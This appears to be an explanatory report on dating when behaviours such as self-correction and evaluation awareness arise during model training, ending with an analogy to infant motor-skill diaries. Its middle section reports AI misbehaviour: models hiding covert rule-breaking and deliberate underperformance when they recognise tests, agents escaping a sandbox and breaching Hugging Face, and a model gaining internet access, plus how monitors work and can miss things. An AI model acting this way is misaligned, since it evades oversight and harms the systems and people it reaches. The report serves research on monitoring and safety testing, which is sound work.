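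Open-Reasoner-Zero used the word "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Its gain in accuracy looks larger than it was, because the pretrained model did badly with the test's prompt format. General-Reasoner is the one exception among the 18 runs. It mostly used the word for real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data had left a latent tendency to use the word, but they could not confirm this.

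OLMo 3 gives the clearest history, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. "Wait" was almost absent throughout pretraining. It became common during mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text, which here included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, after which the rate fell to around 12.

The team tested three checkpoints from pretraining and one from mid-training, at step 47,700, so "wait" could have become common at any point between the last two. The pretrained model also solved almost none of the problems, and if it barely attempted them, it had little to correct. The meaning of the word changed as well. A panel of people read 27 uses of "wait" from each stage and judged only two from pretraining to be reflective, compared with 15 from mid-training.

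Reinforcement learning does not always make "wait" more common, even in a model that already uses it. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting level, while in the released run it rose to 1.58 times its starting level by the same step.

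In another experiment, they used 512 correct solutions to teach a small Qwen model to begin sentences with "Wait," after which the word appeared 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not occur once in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Training had also favoured shorter answers, because nearly half of the model's answers had been hitting the length limit. The team repeated the experiment with a much higher limit and the word still almost disappeared, so length was not the main reason. However, they had inserted "Wait," as a habit of style, and reinforcement learning may affect a habit that doesn't help solve the problem differently from a real check.

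Kou and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base or DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and none of their 18 runs used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The closest parallel is OLMo 3, since its base model and DeepSeek-V3-Base had both been trained on written reasoning and could already produce "wait". Based on that comparison, DeepSeek's run probably increased the use of a word that the base model already produced.

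### DeepSeek's claim at its strongest

The base model sometimes corrects itself, so reinforcement learning did not create self-correction from nothing. But the training run may still have turned a rare and unreliable behaviour into a dependable strategy.

Reinforcement learning is well suited to producing this change. It can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally, but 5.3 million answers give it many chances to do so. If one answer in 1,000 included a successful check, each batch of 8,192 would contain about eight. On hard questions, those answers would receive large advantages, and the next batch would probably contain more of them. Guo and colleagues similarly write that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning and that reinforcement learning unlocks it.

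Kou and colleagues provide the best evidence that such a change can happen, although their paper mainly challenges DeepSeek's account. They gave OLMo 3 checkpoints two versions of a partly finished solution, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
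| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

They summarised the difference with a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct work)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 would mean that the model wrote "wait" equally often in both cases. d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" had become a better sign of an error as well as a more common word. The team had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it spread.

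*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models and compared one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, before and after training. If training had only made the model's existing good answers more likely, the original should have caught up when given more attempts. With up to 128 attempts at each competition problem, the trained version's solve rate was still 13 to 30 percentage points higher. This is good evidence of a large change, but it cannot show that the original was incapable of producing the solutions, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 128 about 88% of the time.

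However, according to Kou and colleagues, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found that changes of approach partway through an answer did not become more frequent across the checkpoints of their runs. Whether a rare behaviour becomes a strategy may therefore depend on the model and the training method. Nobody has published a similar inserted-error test of DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself.

### Four events with four dates

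Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase, "the emergence of self-correction", for several events. They can happen at very different times:

| Event | Evidence that would date it | What is known for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| First instance | A real self-correction in the answers of an early enough model | Before the run began |
| Rise in frequency | Counts on the same kind of question, adjusted for length | Gradual for the ten words together, and mostly after step 8,000 for "wait" |
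| Causal contribution to correct answers | Experiments that remove or add the behaviour | Unknown |
| Reliable use | Responses to errors and to correct work at successive checkpoints | Unknown |

Word counts can show when a word became more frequent, provided that conditions stay the same, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At Kou and colleagues' usual temperature of 1.0, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, the rate was 76.5, while the base model's rate hardly changed. An analyst who changed the temperature between two checkpoints could therefore create or hide a large rise.

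A word count can only give the latest possible date for the first self-correction, because earlier instances may have gone unrecorded or used different words. Someone also has to read each example to confirm that it is self-correction, since "wait" may appear in a problem about a bus queue.

Counts cannot show that the behaviour contributed to correct answers. Xie and colleagues found that answers containing "verify" earned higher rewards than answers without it, and answers containing "re-evaluate" earned much higher rewards. Answers containing "recheck" or the unhyphenated "reevaluate" earned lower rewards. Spelling cannot affect whether a strategy works, so these differences must partly reflect the questions and styles of answer in which the words occur. "Reevaluate" was also very rare, which makes its score unreliable.

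Removing the words is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Kou and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which preventing models from writing 17 such words barely reduced the accuracy of those trained by reinforcement learning. In another, by Qian and colleagues (2025), suppressing similar words reduced accuracy. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a model that cannot write "wait" may still check its work using other words. Kou and colleagues instead added "Wait," after correct steps. This made OLMo 3 revise its work more often according to one grading model, especially after reinforcement learning, but that model's judgments matched people's poorly, and the team treats the result as inconclusive.

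A better experiment would study self-correction itself instead of the word. Researchers could take answers in which the model corrected itself, cut them off just before the correction, and have the same checkpoint write many new endings for each. Comparing endings to the same unfinished answer, with and without a correction, would remove most of the effect of difficulty. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show when corrections began to help.

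Reliable use is the most demanding of the four, and a rise in d′ is not enough to establish it, as the OLMo 3 results show. If one step in 20 contained an error, then at the rates measured after reinforcement learning, only about 13% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 11% before. Most would still follow correct steps, because those are far more common. The test also recorded only whether the model wrote "wait", not whether it went on to fix the mistake. A full test of reliability would set minimum rates for noticing and correcting errors and a maximum rate for spoiling correct work, then find the checkpoint from which the model met all of them.

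### Coding behaviours instead of words

Zeng and colleagues argue that keywords are only weakly related to reasoning strategies. They had GPT-4o mark four behaviours in the answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working through possible cases. They reported the share of answers that contained each behaviour as training went on.

The two methods give very different results for Mistral-Small-24B. In GPT-4o's classification, checking and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%, which Zeng and colleagues describe as reflection emerging from scratch. Kou and colleagues found "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens from the trained model, either in garbled text or after the final answer, so a word count would have missed the change. In Zeng and colleagues' example, the model substitutes its solution back into the original expression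 and, when the check fails, writes "let's try another possibility".

The coding also showed that the effects of training depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters showed strong reasoning behaviours from the start, and these changed little even as accuracy improved. Mistral 7B's longer answers were incoherent text in several languages, which a measure of length alone would have counted as more reasoning.

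A model that grades behaviour can make errors that reverse the apparent direction of a trend. Kou and colleagues had a panel of people label 60 sentences from OLMo 3, some from before reinforcement learning and some from late in the run, and compared the panel's labels with those of two grading models. They weighted the results to estimate how often OLMo 3 revised its work overall.

| Who labelled the sentences | Sentences that revise earlier work, before | Late in the run |
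|---|---|---|
| Panel of people | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

One grader's results roughly matched the panel's finding that revision had become more common. The other's showed that it had halved, because that grader marked revisions in the early sentences that people did not. The sample was small, and the panel's later figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Neither grader was GPT-4o, so the result does not show that Zeng and colleagues were wrong. But the graders' results differed enough to show that people need to check a claim such as "almost 0% at the start" against answers from the start of the run, since a grader that misses early examples will make an inherited behaviour look new.

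The two methods work best together. A word search takes little enough compute to run on all 5.3 million answers, and it gives the same result every time. Model-graded coding can find a strategy regardless of the words the model uses, but researchers need to check it separately at each stage of training.

### How many answers it takes to find a rare behaviour

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of a model's answers, and that a researcher reads n independent answers. The chance of seeing it at least once is

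P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of answers, a sample of 500 will contain at least one example only 39% of the time:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39

The researcher would usually find nothing, and would need 2,995 answers for a 95% chance of finding one example. Seeing no examples in 500 answers means only that the true share is probably below 0.6%. The same arithmetic applies to tests for unwanted behaviour.

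Sample size can therefore create a false onset. The table compares a test of 500 answers with one of DeepSeek's batches of 8,192.

| Share of answers with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 500 answers | Chance of seeing it in 8,192 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a team tests the base model on 500 answers and then reads the first full batch from the run. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of answers throughout, the team has a 61% chance of finding none in the base model and will almost certainly find some in the first batch. Reinforcement learning would then seem to have produced the behaviour within a few steps, although its frequency had not changed. To avoid this, the sample from the base model should be at least as large as the samples from the run and use the same questions and temperature. Anyone with a saved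 copy of the base model can generate that many answers.

Larger samples also need more accurate grading. In a batch of 8,192 answers, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear about eight times. Even a grader that found all eight but wrongly flagged 1% of the other answers would add about 82 false examples, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be real. A person could still check those 90 answers in an afternoon, and a single confirmed example is enough to show that the behaviour was already there.

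## Testing frontier models for unwanted behaviour during training

Developers of the largest models also check their models' answers for unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. They usually give the model an invented situation in which it could misbehave and record what it does. A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that arithmetic tests don't have. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run.

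### From 2% to 20.6%

The researchers looked for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, such as remarks that a scenario looks artificial, so the percentages cover only awareness that the model expressed. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, just as Pythia could represent whether a subject was singular or plural before its answers showed it.

The two percentages show that awareness was more common late in the run than early on, but they don't show when it rose or how steadily. Awareness could also have risen above 20.6% and then fallen back to it, as the rate of "wait" rose and then fell in OLMo 3.

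Longer answers could also raise the share of answers that mention a test. Suppose that every 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 2% chance of mentioning one. An answer with 11,400 tokens of reasoning then has a 20.6% chance (1 − 0.98^11.4). Reinforcement learning often lengthens answers, so this share needs to be adjusted for length, just as a word count does.

### How awareness changes a test score

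If a share a of the model's answers show awareness, the overall rate of misbehaviour is

m = a × m(aware) + (1 − a) × m(unaware)

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of cases where it recognises the test and 10% where it doesn't, and that neither rate changes during training. As awareness rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls from 9.8% to 8.1%. Someone comparing the two checkpoints would see an improvement, although the model would behave no differently in situations it took to be real.

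A model's awareness that it is being tested can also hide a change for the worse. If misbehaviour in unrecognised tests rose from 10% to 12.1%, the overall score would stay at 9.8%. A flat score also hid learning in the modular-addition networks, but researchers could detect it with a second measure computed from the weights. To detect the rise in misbehaviour, they would need to know which answers came from a model that had recognised the test.

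Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour or is only correlated with it. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and found causal evidence that awareness made these actions rarer and unawareness made them more common. In the same study, training against covert actions reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that awareness caused part of the drop.

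That is good evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't supply a corrected score, because awareness that the model doesn't write down still affects the results. Comparing only the answers without signs of awareness doesn't solve the problem either. The model probably recognises the crudest scenarios first, so the unrecognised scenarios at a late checkpoint would be more realistic than those at an early one. A fairer comparison would give several checkpoints the same scenarios, each with and without obvious signs of a test, and report awareness and misbehaviour separately for each version.

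OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. An example for the lowest tier is a model that, if prompted, can understand it is being evaluated, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. In the highest tier, a model is so aware of its situation that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it has escaped human control.

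### What prompts a test

A model can change during training, so when developers test it matters as well as what they test for. Developers' early safety policies tied testing to the amount of computation used in training. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase and added a limit of three months since the last evaluation. A comment in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it was unclear whether the three-month limit applied during training or only afterwards.

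Effective compute also includes improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The methods normally stay the same within one pretraining run, so effective compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found that they typically provided for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

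The newer rules rely more on dates, stages of development and the developer's judgement. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), for developers of general-purpose AI, calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, explains that developers should run lighter evaluations at trigger points during that lifecycle. They should also reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate. One such framework, in METR's *Safety security framework diff* (2025), sets trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations throughout development and deployment.

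Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks concerning serious misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the point in training when the risk arose. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

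| Policy | What prompts a test or a report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first framework | A doubling of effective training compute |
| Anthropic's earlier policy | A fourfold increase, or three months since the last evaluation |
| EU code | Trigger points during the model's lifecycle |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Deployment, with risk assessment that "may" also take place during development |
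| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, a much more capable public model, or a determination that an internal model is much riskier |

These rules don't all cover the same thing. A Risk Report describes tests a developer has already done, and Anthropic may test its models far more often than it reports on them. The six-month interval in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* is how often OpenAI commits to reconsider whether its reports under EU rules need updating. It does not limit how much training can pass between tests.

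### How much training fits between two tests

The 44-day main pretraining stage of OLMo 3 32B makes the compute rules concrete. Suppose that a developer tested the last checkpoint of such a run and had tested as rarely as each rule allowed before that:

| Rule | Tokens since the previous test | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at every doubling | 2.75 trillion | 328,000 | 22 days |
| Test at every fourfold increase | 4.1 trillion | 492,000 | 33 days |
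| Test every three months | 5.5 trillion | 656,000 | 44 days |

If checkpoints were saved every 20 billion tokens, a researcher would have about 137 to examine within the last doubling. Under any of these rules, OLMo 3's collapse on simple sums at 2.19 trillion tokens and its recovery would fall between two tests. Under a three-month rule, the entire run could start and finish between tests.

Spacing tests by multiples of compute makes them more frequent early in training, but still not frequent enough to catch some changes. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is a single doubling. A developer that tested at 2 and 8 billion tokens would miss the whole transition. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* also describes in-context learning as emerging over a fivefold increase in compute, and concludes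 that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less, so a fourfold interval between tests might be unsafe. Induction heads aren't dangerous in themselves, but they show that a useful mechanism can form within the permitted interval.

Compute-based rules leave a larger gap in testing during reinforcement learning. The starting model has already used a great deal of compute, so the total doubles only when reinforcement learning has used as much as all the earlier training. A run that uses a tenth as much raises the total by only 10%. A rise in evaluation awareness like the one Apollo Research and OpenAI found could therefore happen without triggering a test under either compute rule.

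In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, defined by perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.

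This has an advantage over counting compute, because Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about the same on many tests when their losses were equal. But like counting compute, it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The other evaluations would have to detect most of what changes after pretraining.

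### Monitoring every answer

The alternative to testing at intervals is to watch what the model does throughout the run. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026, in which its agents escaped from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. The new system works in stages:

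1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. When they detect a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Later investigators use more computation than earlier ones.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to its attention.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

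OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model it calls Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models.

The stages are necessary because even a low rate of false alarms would produce thousands of them over a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The later stages can discard most false alarms, but they can't catch a problem that the first stage missed.

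Classifiers that read internal activity don't depend on the model's written output, which makes them valuable when the model may not express its awareness. But like other probes, a classifier fitted to one checkpoint may become less accurate at later ones, because features can change direction during training, as they did in Pythia. Developers would need to retest it on known examples as the run proceeds.

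Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two tests of the system. In the first, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI built the safeguards after studying that incident.

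The second was a real event on 20 September, when a model in training gained access to the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

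One success can't establish how often the system misses incidents, because unnoticed incidents aren't counted. Both cases also involved conspicuous actions. A gradual increase in evaluation awareness doesn't break a rule or cross a network boundary, so researchers have to measure it deliberately.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Measuring monitorability at successive checkpoints would help to interpret the other results, because reported misbehaviour can also fall when the monitor becomes less able to detect it.

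Anthropic's broader goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training methods or data that conflict with the published principles for its models.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It conceded that such documents can't yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation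 or nuclear power, and called full safety cases an aspiration.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track evaluation awareness, meaning whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for it that block further progress. They should also keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. If graders rewarded or penalised the reasoning, training could change what the model wrote down, which would make the measure of awareness less informative.

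A blocking threshold makes the onset of unwanted behaviour a practical question, because someone has to choose the percentage, the scenarios and how often to measure. If a developer had set a 10% limit for the run in the 2025 study and tested only at the start and end, it would have discovered the breach only after the run was over.

卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, in Chinese, describes more fully how OpenAI would enforce the guidelines. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

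Under guidelines that OpenAI was still putting into practice, researchers would look for the cause of a serious incident by ablation or by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point. Resampling works best with a copy of the model from close to the incident, which is a reason to keep more checkpoints despite the storage they need. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and pretraining falls under other rules.

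OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards during development once a model reached Critical, the framework's highest level of risk, whether or not the company planned to release the model. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. For this approach, the useful checkpoint is the first one at which the developer can no longer show that a capability is absent, which may come well before anyone can show that it is present.

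OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it studied smaller ones. This is sensible, but testing small runs can't replace testing during the large one, because the point in training at which a behaviour appears varies with model size and random seed.

### Who can examine the intermediate models

Anyone can download OLMo 3's checkpoints and test them for evaluation awareness, but for the most capable commercial models, outsiders depend on what developers share. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to several versions of GPT-4o over several months before its release. The versions came from different stages of training and safety work, so a change in behaviour between them could have come from further training or from the added safeguards.

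In September 2026, OpenAI said it would allow outside organisations to evaluate the safety of models still in training and development, according to a headline linked from 卜's article. Under the new guidelines, auditors would also have enough access to verify a safety case, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating serious incidents.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers instead receive its Risk Reports with few or no redactions, can ask follow-up questions and publish their assessment. This lets them judge the company's argument, but the process does not include running their own tests on a series of checkpoints. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

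The public reporting rules don't cover most of a training run. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover its publicly deployed models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Neither covers undeployed intermediate checkpoints, so a developer could measure a tenfold rise in evaluation awareness between two such checkpoints and report only the final figure.

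## Infant motor skills and the limits of comparing training with child development

Developmental psychologists, like AI developers, must choose between testing at long intervals and closely recording change as it happens. Psychologists mostly test at long intervals because daily observation is expensive and exhausting. In 2008, one team measured what long intervals miss by taking daily records of infants learning to sit, crawl, stand and walk, deleting most of the days, and looking at what the remaining ones showed. The result matters for anyone who records a skill as simply present or absent, in a child or in a network. Whether children and networks learn in similar ways is a separate question, and the evidence that they do is weak.

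### The microgenetic method

In *The microgenetic method*, Siegler and Crowley (1991) set out three requirements for studying change while it is going on:

1. Researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change.
2. They observe often, relative to the speed of the change.
3. They analyse behaviour trial by trial, to infer what process produced the change.

The more common approach is to compare groups of children at widely spaced ages. Adolph and Robinson (2011), in *Sampling Development*, point out that such a study has to infer each child's path from other children, who may develop at a different speed, by a different route and for different reasons. If ten children each learned to walk overnight, at ages spread evenly between 10 and 15 months, the share of walkers in groups tested at successive ages would rise steadily, although no child improved gradually. Averages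 over many seeds hid a similar split in Zhao and colleagues' networks.

The third requirement matters because an average score can hide a brief intermediate stage. Adolph and Robinson describe research in which some children learning about mathematical equivalence briefly gave a wrong answer aloud while their hands indicated the right one. A researcher recording only the spoken answers would have missed this, just as someone who looks only at a network's output can miss information that a probe finds inside it.

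Successive checkpoints of one run automatically meet the first requirement. Whether they meet the second depends on the capability. Many checkpoint studies don't meet the third because they report only averages. Logs of written answers, like those from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, come closest to meeting all three.

### Eleven families and 32 skills

Adolph, Robinson and colleagues collected diaries from 11 families for *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008). At the end of each day, parents marked which of 32 motor skills they had seen their baby perform. Every skill had a fixed criterion. Standing, for example, meant balancing upright for at least three seconds without holding on to anything. Walking less than three metres counted as a separate skill from walking three metres or more.

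The parents were atypical. Eight of the infants had parents who were professors or doctoral students in psychology or anthropology, and one was Adolph's daughter. Families kept the diary for about a year on average, usually until several weeks after the baby could walk. A twelfth family quit after three months because the parents found it too gruelling.

The team discarded any record missing more than two days in a row or at least 5% of its days overall. This left 261 time series, each covering one skill in one infant, with almost 100,000 daily entries in total.

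To simulate less frequent observation, they kept every second day, then every third, and so on up to every 31st, and filled each gap with the last observation before it. Because the result could depend on the starting day, they tried every possible one, which gave 495 thinned versions of each series.

In the daily records, only 41 of the 261 series (15.7%) showed a single abrupt change. In the other 220, the skill switched between present and absent 3 to 72 times. One infant switched 21 times before standing reliably, while another stood every day from the first time on. Observations two weeks apart would not have distinguished these two infants.

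| Observations | Average switches seen per series | Series that look like one abrupt change | Average error in onset age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.74 | 15.7% | 4.3 days |
| Weekly | 2.51 | 59% | 6.3 days |
| Monthly | 1.20 | 92.7% | 15.1 days |

Weekly visits would strike most developmental researchers as intensive, yet they made about half of the variable series look like a single change. Adolph and colleagues found that an inverse power function described the loss best, which means that it was steepest at the shortest intervals. If d is the number of days between observations, a curve of this kind through the daily and weekly averages is roughly

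switches seen = 11.74 ÷ d^0.79

This predicts that observing every second day would catch 58% of the switches, close to the 57% that Adolph and Robinson report. It predicts that observing monthly would catch 0.8 switches, which is too low, because a skill that a baby eventually masters will normally show at least one.

The simulation also made infrequent visits look more informative than they are. Each observation the team kept was a parent's summary of a whole day, but a psychologist who visits for an hour sees far less. Testing a checkpoint is more like the short visit, because it measures the model at one step rather than over a stretch of training.

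### Dating the onset of a skill

The first day on which a baby manages to stand may be a fluke, so the team dated the start of stable performance instead. Their algorithm keeps a running total, A:

A(today) = E + 0.8 × A(yesterday)

E is 1 if the baby showed the skill that day and 0 otherwise. If the baby performs the skill every day, A rises towards its maximum of 5. Once A reaches 75% of that maximum, which takes seven consecutive days starting from zero, the algorithm counts the skill as stable. It then dates the onset to the last earlier point at which A was below 10% of the maximum. This is a form of sustained onset with a short waiting period.

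To get more cases, the team also shuffled the order of the days within each two-week block, 25 times per series. Shuffling alone moved the estimated onset by 4.3 days on average, so the table shows an error even for daily observation. Much of the error for weekly observation therefore comes from the shuffling, not from observing less often.

With observations every 30 days, 37.5% of the onset estimates were off by more than 14 days, which the team considers enough to seriously compromise theories about motor skills, and the worst was off by 109 days. Late estimates also became more common with longer intervals, rising from 34.3% with weekly observations to 59% at 30-day intervals.

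Some of this lateness comes from how the team filled the gaps between visits. If a skill appeared between two visits, their method treated it as absent until the second one. With visits every 30 days, even a skill that appeared overnight and stayed would be dated 14.5 days late on average, which is nearly all of the error they found. Using the midpoint between the last absence and the first success, as Baherwani and colleagues do with checkpoints, would roughly halve the error in such cases, but it would not recover the lost reversals.

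### Real reversals or careless diaries

The number of switches is very sensitive to mistakes. A parent who overlooks an established skill on one day adds two switches to the record, one down and one up, so five such days add ten. In the team's own simulation of a different problem, a skill that appears overnight and then occurs on 95% of days shows about 11 switches over 100 days, close to the real average of 11.74. A count of switches therefore cannot distinguish faltering progress from a sudden gain followed by occasional days when the skill is absent.

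Adolph and colleagues give several reasons to trust the diaries. In a separate study, 95 less specialised parents kept similar records, and researchers who visited their homes agreed with those records on 11 of 12 measures. The team excluded days when a baby had no access to the floor. They also argue that proud parents are more likely to record a skill that did not occur than to miss one that did, and such errors would usually remove switches from the record. Their best evidence is that 94% of the series eventually settled into stable daily performance. If parents had been forgetful, the gaps should have continued after the baby mastered the skill.

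The team attributes the switching to infants practising at the limit of their ability, so that their best attempt passes the criterion on some days and not on others. If a baby had an even chance of standing for three seconds on any given day, four weeks would produce about 14 switches. The actual average for standing was 14.57.

On this account, an infant's underlying ability may be growing fairly steadily, and the pass mark makes small daily differences look like reversals. All-or-nothing scoring can have the same effect on a network's test results, although it was not the main cause of the reversals in OLMo 3.

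### When sparse measurement hides a jump

Infrequent observation makes motor skills seem to appear more suddenly than they do, but it makes growth in height look smoother than it is. Standard growth charts show children's height as a smooth curve. Adolph and colleagues describe research by Lampl and colleagues, who measured infants every day and found that they grow in spurts. An infant can gain as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day and then not grow for days or weeks.

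Weekly measurements still showed the spurts, but they looked fewer and larger, with longer pauses between them. Quarterly or yearly measurements gave the familiar smooth curve. If a baby grows on only three days out of 90, by one centimetre each time, a chart with only the first and last heights will show steady growth of a third of a millimetre a day.

Both errors occur because a researcher sees only the net change between two observations and has to guess how it happened. The simplest guess is one abrupt switch if the researcher recorded only whether a skill was present or absent, and a straight line if they recorded numbers. A capability that jumped within a few hundred steps can therefore look gradual on a plot of loss from widely spaced checkpoints, and sudden on a plot of passes and failures from the same checkpoints.

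More frequent measurement can also change the theory. In later work, Lampl and colleagues implanted sensors in lambs' leg bones and recorded the bones' length every 167 seconds for three weeks. About 90% of the growth took place while the lambs were lying down, although they lay down only a little over half the time. The team could connect growth with rest only because they measured both on a scale of minutes.

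Ideas about children's vocabulary changed for a similar reason. Psychologists used to believe that children's word learning suddenly speeds up at about 18 months, when they know around 50 words, and proposed various mental breakthroughs to explain it. Ganger and Brent later found that, for most children, a steadily steepening curve fits better than one with a sudden change of speed, so most children showed no sudden change that needed explaining.

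### Why no rule can set the interval in advance

Engineers who record sound have an exact rule for how often to measure. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a signal whose highest frequency is B can be reconstructed if the sampling frequency f satisfies

f > 2B

People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a faithful recording needs more than 40,000 samples a second. If a motor skill came and went in a regular ten-day cycle, its frequency would be 0.1 cycles a day, and observations would have to be less than five days apart.

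But development rarely follows regular cycles, and the theorem requires researchers to know the highest relevant frequency beforehand. A perfectly abrupt change has no highest frequency, so no finite sampling rate could capture its exact timing. Following Collins and Graham, Adolph and colleagues describe choosing a sampling interval as a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers need to know the shape of the change to choose a suitable interval, but they can only discover that shape by observing at such an interval.

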